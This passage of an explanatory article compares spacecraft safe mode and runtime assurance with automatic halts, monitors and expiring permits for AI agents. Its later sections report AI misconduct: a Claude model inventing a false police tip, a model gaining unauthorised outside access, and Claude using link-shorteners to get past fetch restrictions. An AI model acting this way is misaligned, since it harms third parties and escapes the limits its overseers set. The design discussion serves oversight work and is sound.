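Multiplying this by the average number of events that the fitted curve predicts gives the expected loss:

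| Length of flight | Chance of at least one event | Average number of events | Expected time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 16% | 0.17 | 18 hours |
| 100 days | 39% | 0.51 | 2.2 days |
| 200 days | 59% | 0.94 | 4.1 days |
| 365 days | 78% | 1.64 | 7.1 days |

Few missions will lose exactly these amounts. On a 200-day flight, about two in five spacecraft would lose no time, while some others would lose a week or more. Pujari and colleagues therefore designed for a bad case. They simulated a proposed six-year Mars orbiter mission a million times, and in 99.7 per cent of the runs the spacecraft lost no more than about 82 days, or 3.7 per cent of the mission.

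### How far to trust the numbers

The model assumes that all events are independent and drawn from the same population. It leaves out cascades, in which one safe-mode entry leads to another, so it makes the worst outages look too rare. A hasty or mistaken recovery can easily cause a cascade. The model also omits the quiet period between a spacecraft's last event and the end of its record, which probably makes events look somewhat too frequent.

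Treating all spacecraft alike is a larger problem. At one event every 245 days, Cassini would have entered safe mode about nine times in its first six years at Saturn, but JPL reported in 2010 that it had done so only twice. The average time between events was 186 days for one Mars mission in the database and 276 days for a mission with electric engines.

Such differences may also explain why the shape parameter for the time between events is below 1. A mixture of reliable and troublesome spacecraft would produce this pattern even if each one's event rate never changed, because the troublesome ones would supply most of the short gaps. The pattern therefore does not necessarily mean that a spacecraft settles down as time passes without a fault. Pujari (2018), in *A Statistical Analysis and Predictive Modeling of Safing Events for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, fitted a two-part curve to the gaps,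 and neither part had a falling rate. The later paper uses the single curve because the two-part version overfitted the data.

Pujari and colleagues also tried a machine-learning model that used each mission's size, destination, length and engine type. At the same 99.7 per cent level, it predicted 11 events for the Mars orbiter where the Weibull model predicted 19, but it also predicted longer outages, so the total time lost was almost the same, at 85 days. The similar totals are mildly reassuring, but the researchers had not yet tested any of the models on a mission left out of the data. The inputs also contain at least one mistake, since a table lists Deep Space 1 as having no electric propulsion, while the paper's introduction correctly says that it did.

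These figures are good enough for a first estimate of how much spare time a mission needs. They should not be used to judge whether a particular spacecraft is reliable, and a team with its own flight record should give that record more weight.

### When the engine has to run for months

A spacecraft that coasts most of the way may lose only four days of data in a four-day outage. But electric engines like BepiColombo's have to run for weeks or months, and safe mode turns them off, causing what engineers call a missed thrust event. Dawn, a NASA probe that visited the asteroid Vesta and the dwarf planet Ceres, ran its ion engines more than 90 per cent of the time during normal cruise, so almost any safe-mode entry would interrupt them.

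An invented spacecraft shows why the lost time can multiply. It has a mass of 1,000 kilograms and an engine that pushes with 0.1 newtons, which changes its speed by 8.64 metres a second per day. The plan has the engine running 90 per cent of the time. In a four-day outage, the spacecraft misses

4 × 0.9 = 3.6 days of thrust, or about 31 metres a second.

If nobody corrected the error, the spacecraft would be about 270,000 kilometres from its planned position after 100 days, ignoring gravity. It can catch up by running the engine continuously, but each day of this recovers only a tenth of a day of missed thrust. Making up the missing 3.6 days therefore takes 36 days, during which the spacecraft has no spare thrust to make up for another outage.

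Dawn also entered safe mode on its way to Ceres, on 11 September 2014. JPL announced on 16 September, in *Dawn Operating Normally After Safe Mode Triggered* (2014), that normal thrusting had resumed. Laipert (2025) reports in *Optimizing Low-Thrust Trajectories for Multiple Missed Thrust Events* that the four days without thrust delayed Dawn's arrival in its first science orbit by 26 days. The mission was in little danger because Dawn, like BepiColombo at Mercury, was approaching slowly, and the team could redesign its capture.

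The effect of an outage also depends on when it happens. *A Missed Thrust Framework for Low-Thrust Spiral Trajectories to the NRHO* (Karn and Wentzel-Long, 2026) studies a route for Gateway, a space station that NASA designed to orbit the Moon. Gateway would first spiral away from Earth for hundreds of days under almost constant thrust. For most of that time, a one-day outage would delay it by roughly one day. Later it would have to line up with a particular path into lunar orbit. If it missed that path, it could try for a later one, but that one might have a very different orientation and need much more propellant.

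Karn and Wentzel-Long use Imken's database only as a starting point. Of its 21 spacecraft, only Deep Space 1 and Dawn had electric propulsion, and only one spacecraft flew a lunar mission. The database's recovery timeline also describes science missions, and Gateway is not a science mission. Karn and Wentzel-Long cite recent missions with electric propulsion as evidence that long outages happen, including an outage on BepiColombo and a lengthy one on NASA's Psyche probe caused by its propellant supply.

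Laipert also takes the event rate from Imken's data, and calculates a roughly 50 per cent chance of more than one outage in a year-long flight and a 10 per cent chance of more than three. Planning for a single outage, as some route models do, is therefore not enough. Laipert's method works out the average result of a route, such as its arrival date or final mass, by weighting each possible number of outages by its probability:

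average result = P(0) × result with none + P(1) × average with one + P(2) × average with two + …

The software finds the average with one outage by dividing the route into segments, inserting an outage in each in turn, and finding the best way to continue. With 50 segments, this takes 50 calculations for one outage, 1,225 for two and 230,300 for four. To keep the work manageable, Laipert makes an outage equally likely at any time, which is reasonable because the fitted shape parameter is close to 1. He also gives every outage the same length, which ignores the rare long recoveries that do the most damage.

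Designers can add extra propellant, more powerful solar arrays or planned periods without thrust, called coasts, to absorb these delays. Laipert considers an example, based on a proposed Mars sample-return spacecraft, with a coast of perhaps 60 to 90 days before arrival. If an outage occurs earlier, the spacecraft can use some of the coast to make up the missing thrust. A longer coast protects against more outages, but it reduces the mass the spacecraft can deliver to Mars.

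## Letting AI software fly a spacecraft with a safe mode behind it

Much of the time lost to safe mode is spent waiting for people on Earth to work out what happened. Software that could plan and make repairs on board would shorten some of these interruptions and prevent others. But it can also fail in its own ways, so the teams that have tried it on real spacecraft have kept a simpler backup.

### Remote Agent

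In May 1999, NASA let AI software called Remote Agent fly Deep Space 1, with the spacecraft's safe mode as a backup. NASA had launched the probe the previous October to test new technology. Instead of sending a timed list of commands, operators gave Remote Agent goals, such as running the ion engine for no more than 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the software's three parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive broke the schedule down into commands, and a diagnosis program called Livingstone checked whether the commands had worked and suggested repairs. All three relied on models of the spacecraft that engineers had written by hand, whereas most AI systems today learn from data.

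Remote Agent controlled the ion engine, the camera, the navigation software, attitude control and some power switches. The ordinary flight software carried out Remote Agent's commands and kept its own fault protection. The designers set Remote Agent's fault thresholds slightly lower than those of the ordinary fault protection, so that Remote Agent would respond first. If it did not fix a fault quickly enough, the ordinary fault protection would terminate Remote Agent and deal with the fault. A single command, from the ground or from fault protection, could disable Remote Agent completely.

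With that command available, the team saw only two ways Remote Agent could endanger the spacecraft. It could use up memory, computing time or radio capacity, or it could send a bad command. Engineers tested the first by running a script that consumed those resources. For the second, specialists in each part of the spacecraft reviewed the commands Remote Agent issued in rehearsals, and a program checked them against the flight rules.

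Remote Agent took over on the morning of Monday 17 May, US Pacific time. The operators then simulated a camera switch stuck in the on position. According to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), Remote Agent tried several times to turn the camera off, then made a new plan that allowed for the camera's extra power use. It photographed its target asteroids and started the ion engine.

At about 7 a.m. on Tuesday the team realised that Remote Agent had not turned the engine off when it should have. Its executive had deadlocked because there was no lock to stop two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, from interfering with each other. If they ran in the wrong order, each would wait indefinitely for a signal from the other. On the ground, they had run in the right order thousands of times. Two years earlier, researchers using SPIN, a program that works through the possible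 orders of events in software, had found an error with exactly the same structure.

The spacecraft was healthy, and a signal took only about 13.5 minutes to go there and back. The operators therefore left Remote Agent as it was and sent commands to find out more before they stopped the experiment late that afternoon. Rayman writes that a back-up command, which Remote Agent had issued when it started the engine, turned the engine off. By then Remote Agent had met 70 per cent of its objectives, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives*.

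The ordinary fault protection apparently never triggered, because the spacecraft was healthy, with its engine running, and had crossed no limit. Remote Agent was still running and sending telemetry, so a watchdog timer that checked only whether the software was active would not have triggered either. The back-up command worked because it did not depend on detecting the deadlock, much like the scheduled reset that would have turned Voyager 2's antenna back to Earth.

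The team wrote a patch and a new six-hour test overnight. The project's managers accepted the test but rejected the patch, which they thought had not been tested enough. Remote Agent flew again on Friday 21 May with the known bug, because the team judged a second deadlock very unlikely in six hours and had prepared a procedure in case it happened. During the test, a message about the engine went missing, and Remote Agent's record of the engine's state no longer matched its actual state. The error proved harmless, and the experiment met its remaining objectives.

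### Checking a plan before anything moves

An AI system's mistakes do less harm if it only drafts a plan, and conventional software or people check the plan before the machine moves. In February 2025, Stanford University researchers tested this on Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across that uses fans to fly inside the International Space Station. They trained a small neural network to suggest a path between two points (Banerjee, Cauligi and Pavone, 2025, *Flight Validation of Learning-Based Trajectory Optimization for the Astrobee Free-Flyer*). A conventional optimiser then adjusted the path repeatedly until it satisfied the constraints on the robot's motion and avoided obstacles.

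| Type of path | Optimiser steps without the network | Steps with the network | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight movement | 2,096 | 2,357 | 12% more |
| Movement with rotation | 634 | 254 | 60% fewer |
| Obstacles like those in training | 4,182 | 2,106 | 50% fewer |
| Unfamiliar obstacles | 2,855 | 3,065 | 7% more |

The optimiser found a valid path from every draft. With unfamiliar obstacles, however, the final path scored about 12 per cent worse on the measure the optimiser minimises than the path it found without the network, so a poor draft could make the path less efficient as well as slower to compute. Stanford University's *AI advances robot navigation on the International Space Station* (2025) reports that Astrobee flew 18 paths twice each, once with the network's draft and once without. The team had a spare robot, and operators could abort a run. The obstacles were virtual,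 so the flight was a better test of planning speed than of safety.

Perseverance's operators used a similar arrangement in December 2025, when Anthropic's AI model Claude planned two of the rover's drives. Claude worked on Earth from orbital images and slope data. It identified hazards such as boulders and sand ripples, and wrote a route as a chain of waypoints in the rover's command language. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then reviewed and revised its own work.

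Engineers ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). They also reviewed the routes themselves and made minor changes. At a narrow corridor between sand ripples, they divided the route more precisely, using ground-level pictures that Claude had not seen. (JPL says that the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners, which does not quite fit with this detail from Anthropic.)

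Once Perseverance was moving, its AutoNav software could steer around obstacles between waypoints, and limits like those on Curiosity's drives could presumably have stopped the rover. It drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, and people could have rejected either plan before sending it from Earth. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude this way will halve route-planning time, but two drives are too few to confirm that.

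### Learned software at the controls

Nobody can review an AI's commands in advance if it issues a new one every second. A neural network issued commands at that rate on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite built by two German universities and in orbit since January 2025. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) trained the network entirely in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions and receives a higher score for better results. Operators chose the target attitude. Once a second, the network took in 39 numbers, including the satellite's attitude error, turning rate and wheel speeds, and set the torque of its three reaction wheels.

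A separate software module, the Safety Cage, compared the satellite's telemetry with fixed limits. The main limits were 1,500 revolutions a minute for two wheels, 700 for the third, and a turning rate of 20 degrees a second about any axis. If the satellite exceeded a limit, the Safety Cage would turn off the network and leave the satellite idle, with no commands going to the wheels. An operator would then have to reset it. Idling is safe for InnoCube because the solar panels on all four of its long sides generate enough power even while it tumbles. The team also limited each experiment to 15 minutes.

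The wheel limits themselves restrict how fast the satellite can turn. If the satellite and a wheel both start at rest, conservation of angular momentum gives

turning rate = wheel speed × wheel's moment of inertia / satellite's moment of inertia.

With the values Djebko and colleagues give, a wheel at its limit turns InnoCube at roughly 12 degrees a second around either of its short axes, but roughly 24 around its long axis. The wheel limits therefore keep the satellite below 20 degrees a second around the short axes without monitoring, but the long axis still needs the separate check on turning rate.

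The first manoeuvre, on 30 October 2025, brought InnoCube to within 1 degree of its target on every axis in 114 seconds. In two sets of tests in December, a retrained version of the network did the same in all 13 manoeuvres, taking 44 to 124 seconds. InnoCube's ordinary controller succeeded in only 5 of 13, but engineers had tuned it for a mission that only needed pointing to within 17 degrees. The team measured attitude with gyroscopes alone, so the tests show how well the network reduced the measured error but not where the satellite was actually pointing.

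The Safety Cage never had to turn off the network, so these flights did not test the switch to idling after a real fault. The Safety Cage is also part of the attitude control software, so a failure of the computer running that software could presumably disable both the network and its monitor.

A similar switch did happen on Astrobee on 27 May 2025, in a separate experiment by the US Naval Research Laboratory. *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team replaced the robot's ordinary controller with one trained by reinforcement learning. The new controller had been less accurate in simulations than the one it replaced. In about seven minutes in space, it undocked the robot, moved it, turned it both ways and tried to dock again.

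During the first docking attempt, the robot's position error passed the threshold set for the learned controller. Astrobee's software automatically switched back to the ordinary controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator ordered a second attempt, and the learned controller docked the robot during a loss of signal. The team could not establish what went wrong the first time, but suspected the system that estimates the robot's position. The ordinary controller also relies on that system, so a worse error of the same kind might have affected both controllers.

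More flights followed in 2026. In August, the US military let a neural network control a satellite's attitude in orbit for the first time, according to *Военные США впервые передали управление спутником искусственному интеллекту прямо на орбите* (Darth Sahara, 2026). Later that month, SatNews reported a test of an "AI pilot" on a satellite in low Earth orbit (*Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy*, 2026). In November, *A robot just built a structure autonomously in space* (Howell, 2026) reported that a robot had built part of an antenna in orbit.

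### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance is an arrangement in which a simple, trusted monitor watches a complex controller and switches to a simple backup before a limit is broken. The Naval Research Laboratory's switch on Astrobee was a form of it. InnoCube's Safety Cage was another, with idling as the backup. In general it works like this:

1. The complex controller issues a command.
2. The monitor calculates whether the backup could still keep the craft within its limits if it had to take over now.
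3. If it could, the command goes through.
4. If it could only just do so, the monitor cuts off the complex controller and the backup takes over.
5. The backup stays in control until the craft is well clear of the limit and an operator, or a second rule, allows the complex controller to return.

The monitor needs only a description of what the backup can do, and it can work without modeling the complex controller or evaluating whether its command is a good one.

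In an invented case, a learned controller is flying a small craft towards a space station at 0.5 metres a second. The craft must not cross a line just short of the station. The backup can brake at 0.05 metres per second squared, and it takes 1 second to start braking after the monitor switches. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5² / (2 × 0.05) = 0.5 + 2.5 = 3.0 metres.

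The monitor must therefore switch while the craft is still at least 3.0 metres from the line. If it switches at 2.9 metres, the craft crosses the line at 0.1 metres a second. If the monitor checks the distance only once a second, it must switch at any reading below 3.5 metres, because the craft could be closer than 3.0 metres by the next check.

The switching distance depends heavily on what the designer assumes. The numbers in this table are also invented.

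| Change to the example | Latest distance to switch |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 m |
| Craft moves at 1 m/s | 11.0 m |
| Backup takes 3 seconds to start | 4.0 m |
| Half the braking thrusters have failed | 5.5 m |
| Complex controller speeds up at 0.05 m/s² during the 1-second delay | 3.6 m |
| All three of the problems above: slow start, weak brakes, speeding up | 10.2 m |

Allowing for all three problems makes the monitor safer, but the learned controller can then no longer fly the last 10 metres. Slowing the approach is better, because at 0.1 metres a second, allowing for the same problems takes only 1.8 metres.

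The monitor's calculation is useless if its distance or speed is wrong. A monitor that shares its only sensor with the controller could miss an error, as Hitomi's Sun check did. The backup also has to be safe at the moment it takes over. InnoCube can idle safely, but idling near the Sun would destroy Parker Solar Probe, and idling during an orbit-insertion burn would let a spacecraft fly past the planet. Some failures, like Remote Agent's deadlock, break no physical limit, so the monitor also needs deadlines for actions that must end.

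### Repairing faults or enforcing limits

Engineers who want AI to diagnose and repair faults hope to make safe mode rarer. Remote Agent is still a useful example of how this could work:

1. Livingstone had a model of each component, with its normal states, its known failures and an "unknown" state for anything else.
2. When the executive sent a command, Livingstone compared the sensor readings with what the models predicted.
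3. If they disagreed, it searched for the most likely combination of component states that would explain the readings.
4. It then looked for the least costly commands that would still achieve the current goals.

Suppose the executive turns off a switch, but a sensor still shows a current of 0.3 amps. Either the switch is still on or the sensor is wrong, and the simplest response is to send the command again. The diagnosis only has to be good enough to choose a repair. In one of the faults simulated for the flight, Livingstone could not determine which of two thruster valves had stuck shut, but the same change of control mode would work around either. A model of the whole spacecraft also helps prevent repairs that cause new problems. On Deep Space 1, for example, restarting the electronics that steered the engine would also interrupt control of the solar panels.

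Remote Agent's designers did not expect it to repair every fault. According to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, the software tried a quick fix, then a new plan, and if the problem was too serious, it stopped trying and waited for help from Earth. Six months after the experiment, a real fault on Deep Space 1 ended in much the same way. The spacecraft's star tracker failed in November 1999, and after several attempts to fix it, the ordinary protective software put the spacecraft into a safe standby state, SpaceRef reported.

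Evidence from flight is still limited. Remote Agent's main tests used false sensor readings to imitate faults that its designers had chosen. *Modeling Considerations for Developing Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft and Simulators* (2024) reports no known case of a spacecraft operating with end-to-end autonomy in deep space for an extended part of its mission. Djebko and colleagues cite a 2025 simulation study in which a learned controller turned a satellite's solar panels towards the Sun after an unknown attitude control failure, without a model of the fault. That ability would be valuable in safe mode.

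The main objection to onboard repair is that it is hard to test, because the software can respond in so many ways. Remote Agent's developers filed 580 problem reports in two years. Their early planner tests assumed that turns would take at most 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. During the two-day flight plan, a fault could have forced the planner to start again at any of 172,800 seconds. The team tested 88 cases, chosen around the times when the plan's structure would change, and concluded that the planner would fail at about 0.5 per cent of the possible start times. The approach was sensible, but the deadlock was in the executive, and the team had put much less effort into checking the executive's underlying program.

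Fixed limits avoid much of this work. Chapin and colleagues point out that engineers can analyse conventional controllers mathematically, but cannot yet verify learned ones to the same standard. With a trusted monitor and backup, engineers can concentrate on proving that those two work, and can change the AI without redesigning its limits. InnoCube's operators could load a new network from a file of about 105 kilobytes while the Safety Cage stayed in place.

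The limits should also be outside the AI's control. *AstroAgentBench* (2026) tested AI agents, systems that take a series of actions with little human input, on planning space missions. Some of the failures came from an agent that kept relying on a simulator it had written, even after the simulator's results conflicted with the official verifier's. A fixed check would have stopped such a plan whatever the simulator predicted. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (2025) reports ground tests of this approach on CADRE, a team of lunar rovers that plan their work together. When the rovers' movements broke a shared constraint, the check stopped all of them, as intended.

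Fixed limits do not repair a broken spacecraft, however. If InnoCube's Safety Cage had triggered, the satellite would have sat idle until an operator reset it, just as in an ordinary safe mode. Tight limits could make such interruptions more frequent. The flights so far provide better evidence for enforcing limits than for onboard repair, but there is good reason to use both on a distant mission.

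Remote Agent's staggered thresholds show how to combine them. The repair software gets the first attempt, and ordinary fault protection takes over if it runs out of time. The designer can calculate how long to allow:

time for repairs = time until the damage is irreversible − time safe mode needs − margin.

In another invented case, a spacecraft has turned away from the Sun and its battery will last 90 minutes. Safe mode may need 25 minutes to turn the solar panels back, and the designer wants a 15-minute margin. That leaves the repair software 50 minutes, or less if its attempts use extra power. After that, fault protection should take over even if the software predicts that its next attempt will succeed.

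## Designing a self-triggered halt for AI systems people cannot reach in time

Most AI agents run in data centres, where a command to stop arrives in a fraction of a second. It can still arrive too late. The invented orbiter with the draining battery died even when it circled the Earth, because nobody was in contact when the fault began. Distance matters just as little for an AI system, which is out of timely reach if

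time until the harm is irreversible < time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to take effect.

A command takes more than an hour to reach a spacecraft at Saturn. Commands usually reach an AI agent almost instantly, and most of the delay in stopping it comes from the time people take to notice a problem.

### A false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic AI model, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One of the pages had a police tip form. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False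 Homicide Tip* (2026).

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. That delay was 36 times as long as an exchange of signals with Voyager 1. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, but they still called the delay "unacceptable".

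Only an automatic halt could have prevented the tip, because no person watching a log could have acted in the moment before Claude submitted the form. Once it was submitted, people might have had hours or days to withdraw it before a detective wasted time on it, so monitoring that was fast enough for them to notice it in that time would have been sufficient.

Noticing a problem can take longer still, even when records of it exist. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to an outside system in January 2026. The company did not find the case until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what the models had done) but left out the set that contained this case. The company then searched 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant.

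The time people take to decide adds to the delay. OpenAI told members of the US Congress in September 2026 that its staff have 30 minutes to verify an alert about a misbehaving model (Goryachev, 2026, *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*). If an agent kept running for those 30 minutes at two actions a second, a rate chosen for illustration, it would take 3,600 actions. OpenAI also said it was working towards fully autonomous shutdown.

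When the people around a task change their habits, they can gain or lose the ability to reach it in time. All the times in this table are invented.

| Task | Harm is irreversible after | Time to notice | Time to decide | In timely reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report for someone to read tomorrow | 16 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | Yes |
| Deleting files, with backups kept for 30 days | 30 days | 3 days | 1 day | Yes |
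| The same, but staff check the logs every six weeks | 30 days | up to 42 days | 1 day | Not always |
| Emailing customers | 1 second | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | No |

### "A halt in a safe state"

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, contains a requirement much like safe mode, although that requirement does not apply yet. In the amended text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button, and the interruption must bring it to "a halt in a safe state".

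The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and border control, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

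Article 14 gives the stop button to a person. It doesn't define a safe state or explicitly require a system to halt itself. However, it does require that people can oversee the system effectively, with measures that match its risks and autonomy. A provider whose system can do serious harm in two seconds would struggle to meet that standard with a button alone, so the law may push some designers towards an automatic halt. Goryachev reports that a US bill introduced in July 2026 would require powerful AI systems to have a shutdown capability.

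### Choosing what the agent stops in

A designer can start as spacecraft designers do, by deciding what state the system should fall back to. Suppose a purchasing agent orders a company's supplies, pays invoices and emails suppliers. If its operators cut it off between sending a payment and recording it, the next agent may pay the same invoice again.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, proposes that users should always be able to start a graceful shutdown of an agent. They could stop one kind of action, for example by withdrawing the agent's access to a bank account, or end its work altogether. In the paper's example, an agent stops while arranging a meeting for five people, after inviting only two. Before sending any invitations, the agent sets up a fallback, such as a script that will tell anyone already invited that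 the meeting may not happen. The script doesn't need the agent, so it also works if the agent crashes.

For the purchasing agent, the right fallback depends on what the halt interrupts:

| Unfinished work | What should happen at the halt |
|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Stop at once |
| Payment sent but not recorded | Finish the record |
| 200 of 500 database entries changed | Restore the old entries |
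| A supplier needs an answer today | Hand over to a named employee |
| Orders scheduled for next week | Suspend them until someone has checked them |

The halt should stop next week's orders, just as it should stop a spacecraft's stored command sequence. Shavit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of its task. The original user should be able to shut down all of them too.

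The AI designer's job is easier in one way. A spacecraft in safe mode has to keep its computer, heaters and receiver working, but a purchasing agent has no equipment that will freeze if it stops. A small conventional program can keep the records, run the fallback and wait for instructions, so the AI model does not have to run. The designer can also split a long task into parts so that things are left in order whenever the agent stops, as ESA did with BepiColombo's burns at Mercury.

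The main objection is that much of an agent's state lies outside the agent. A spacecraft is safe if its own power, temperature and attitude are right, but whether the purchasing agent has stopped safely depends on a bank, a database and what a supplier now believes. Shavit and colleagues acknowledge that fallbacks get harder to maintain as tasks become more complex. They also acknowledge that some fallbacks may need a second AI agent to carry them out, which would add complexity to the part of the system the designer most wants to keep simple.

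A partial answer is to delay the actions that affect other people. If the purchasing agent's emails and orders wait in a queue for 15 minutes, and the monitor always detects a problem within 10, a halt can discard the harmful ones before they leave the company. Delaying harm until people can notice the problem is often easier than getting them to notice it sooner. The delay does not help when each step depends on a reply to the last one, as in negotiation by email, which would become very slow.

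Some tasks have no acceptable stopping point. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency, where shutting it down could do more harm than good. In such cases the agent should halt only after a person or another system has taken over, and the designer should arrange for that backup before the agent starts. If no backup is available, it may be better not to use the agent for that task.

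### Choosing what triggers the halt

Spacecraft monitors compare voltages, temperatures and angles with limits. No sensor can measure whether an agent is pursuing the wrong goal. The designer has to use proxies, which are things a program can measure and which often change when an agent goes wrong. Some possible limits for the invented purchasing agent are:

| Proxy | Limit | Harm it would miss |
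|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Can change only the orders database | A bad entry in that database |
| Spending | £500 an order and £2,000 a day | Useless purchases within the budget |
| Scope | Can contact only 40 approved suppliers | A false statement to one of them |
| Speed | 100 outgoing messages an hour | A single damaging message |

The spending row has two limits because the agent could stay under the first one and still place 100 orders of £499, spending £49,900.

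A list like this failed to prevent the Philadelphia tip. Anthropic's instructions barred Claude from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or submitting anything destructive, but Anthropic acknowledges in its report, in a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, that they "did not rule out form submissions". A ban on all forms would have prevented the tip, but it would also have blocked ordinary search boxes. A list of approved websites would have prevented it too, but it would have defeated the experiment's purpose of trying randomly selected pages. Because these limits were only instructions, Claude also had to judge for itself what counted as destructive, which an enforced limit would not have required.

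An agent may also change its behaviour in response to a limit and may find a way around it, unlike a battery, whose voltage does not depend on where engineers set the alarm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past restrictions in its webpage-fetching tool, and others in which it got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues described a subtler route, in which an agent that is allowed to send emails but forbidden to take a certain action could persuade someone else to take it.

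A spacecraft monitor can wait for three bad readings before acting because a real fault usually lasts. That approach works for only some AI failures. An AI system can send a false tip in one action, so its monitor may never get a second reading. The monitor therefore needs to check each irreversible action before the system takes it. For problems that build up, such as spending, it can wait for several readings. It can also count blocked attempts, so that one request for a forbidden website is refused, but three in ten minutes halt the system.

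Anthropic already uses a halt of this kind, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Safing follows much the same steps. This classifier would presumably not have caught the Philadelphia tip, since Anthropic had given that model internet access on purpose.

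False alarms are hard to avoid when harmful actions are rare. In a hypothetical case, a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 20 are harmful. The monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. That produces 19 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 54 is real. If staff spent 30 minutes on each alarm before deciding whether to stop the agent, they would need about 510 hours a day.

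A second check could confirm 90 per cent of the real alarms and only 5 per cent of the false ones. That would leave the company with about 17 real alarms and 50 false ones a day, a far more manageable number, but it would miss three harmful actions a day instead of one. These figures also hold only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and two AI monitors trained in similar ways might easily miss the same things.

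Spacecraft designers deal with false alarms partly by making some halts minimally disruptive, as with Sentinel-1B's Stop Burn. An AI designer can do the same by having the monitor stop one action on weak evidence, withdraw one permission on stronger evidence, and end the whole task only when several signs agree.

### Permission that runs out

Monitors will miss some problems, so a spacecraft also has a command-loss timer, which starts a response when commands stop arriving. The nearest equivalent for an AI agent is a permit to act that expires after a set time unless someone renews it. In 2023, Shavit and colleagues suggested a version in which an agent would periodically "time out" until a person had reviewed and reauthorised it.

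The permit limits how much an agent can do before someone checks:

largest number of unsupervised actions = length of permit × actions per second.

In a hypothetical case, an agent takes two actions a second and has a 10-minute permit. If it goes wrong just after a renewal, it can take up to 600 × 2 = 1,200 actions before the permit expires. If it goes wrong at a random moment, it can take 600 more on average.

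A shorter permit reduces this number but causes more needless stops. Suppose that 1 per cent of renewals fail for an innocent reason, such as a dropped connection or a distracted employee. Over an eight-hour day, the figures would be:

| Length of permit | Most unsupervised actions | Renewals a day | Needless stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 120 | 480 | about 5 a day |
| 10 minutes | 1,200 | 48 | one every 2 days |
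| 1 hour | 7,200 | 8 | one every 12 or 13 days |
| 8 hours | 57,600 | 1 | one every 100 days |

With one-minute permits, an employee would also have to approve the agent's work 480 times a day. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who approve many decisions quickly cannot consider each one properly. Letting a program renew the permit would remove this burden, but also most of the protection. An automatic renewal would show only that the program was still running, like the heartbeat test Hogan criticised, which accepted any value as proof of health. A renewal is better evidence of health if it depends on something the agent cannot supply, such as an employee's check of a few recent orders.

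Limiting a permit by number of actions can work better than limiting it by time, because a 10-minute permit allows twice as many actions if the company switches to a model that works twice as fast. The designer can also set both limits and let the permit lapse when the agent reaches either one.

The systems that receive the agent's requests should enforce the permit's expiry. A bank or database can refuse an expired permit whatever the agent does, while a check the agent runs on its own clock works only if the agent cooperates. The permit also should not expire during a step that must finish. Before starting a three-minute transfer, the software can check that more than three minutes remain on the permit and request a renewal if not.

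The comparison's weak point is that silence means different things in the two cases. Engineers design a spacecraft's command-loss response to deal with broken equipment. When an agent hears nothing from its user, the user has most likely just stepped away. People whose work is stopped for no good reason will be tempted to lengthen the permit until it no longer protects them. Letting only part of the permit lapse would be less annoying. After an hour without renewal, for example, the agent could lose its authority to spend money and send messages but still be allowed to read and draft.

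### Who lets the agent start again

After a halt, only people should restore the agent's authority. JPL relies on people to return a spacecraft to normal work after most faults, and the case for doing so is stronger with an AI agent because its judgement may be what failed. Anthropic took this approach in October 2026 when, according to Bot Mutiny, it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these".

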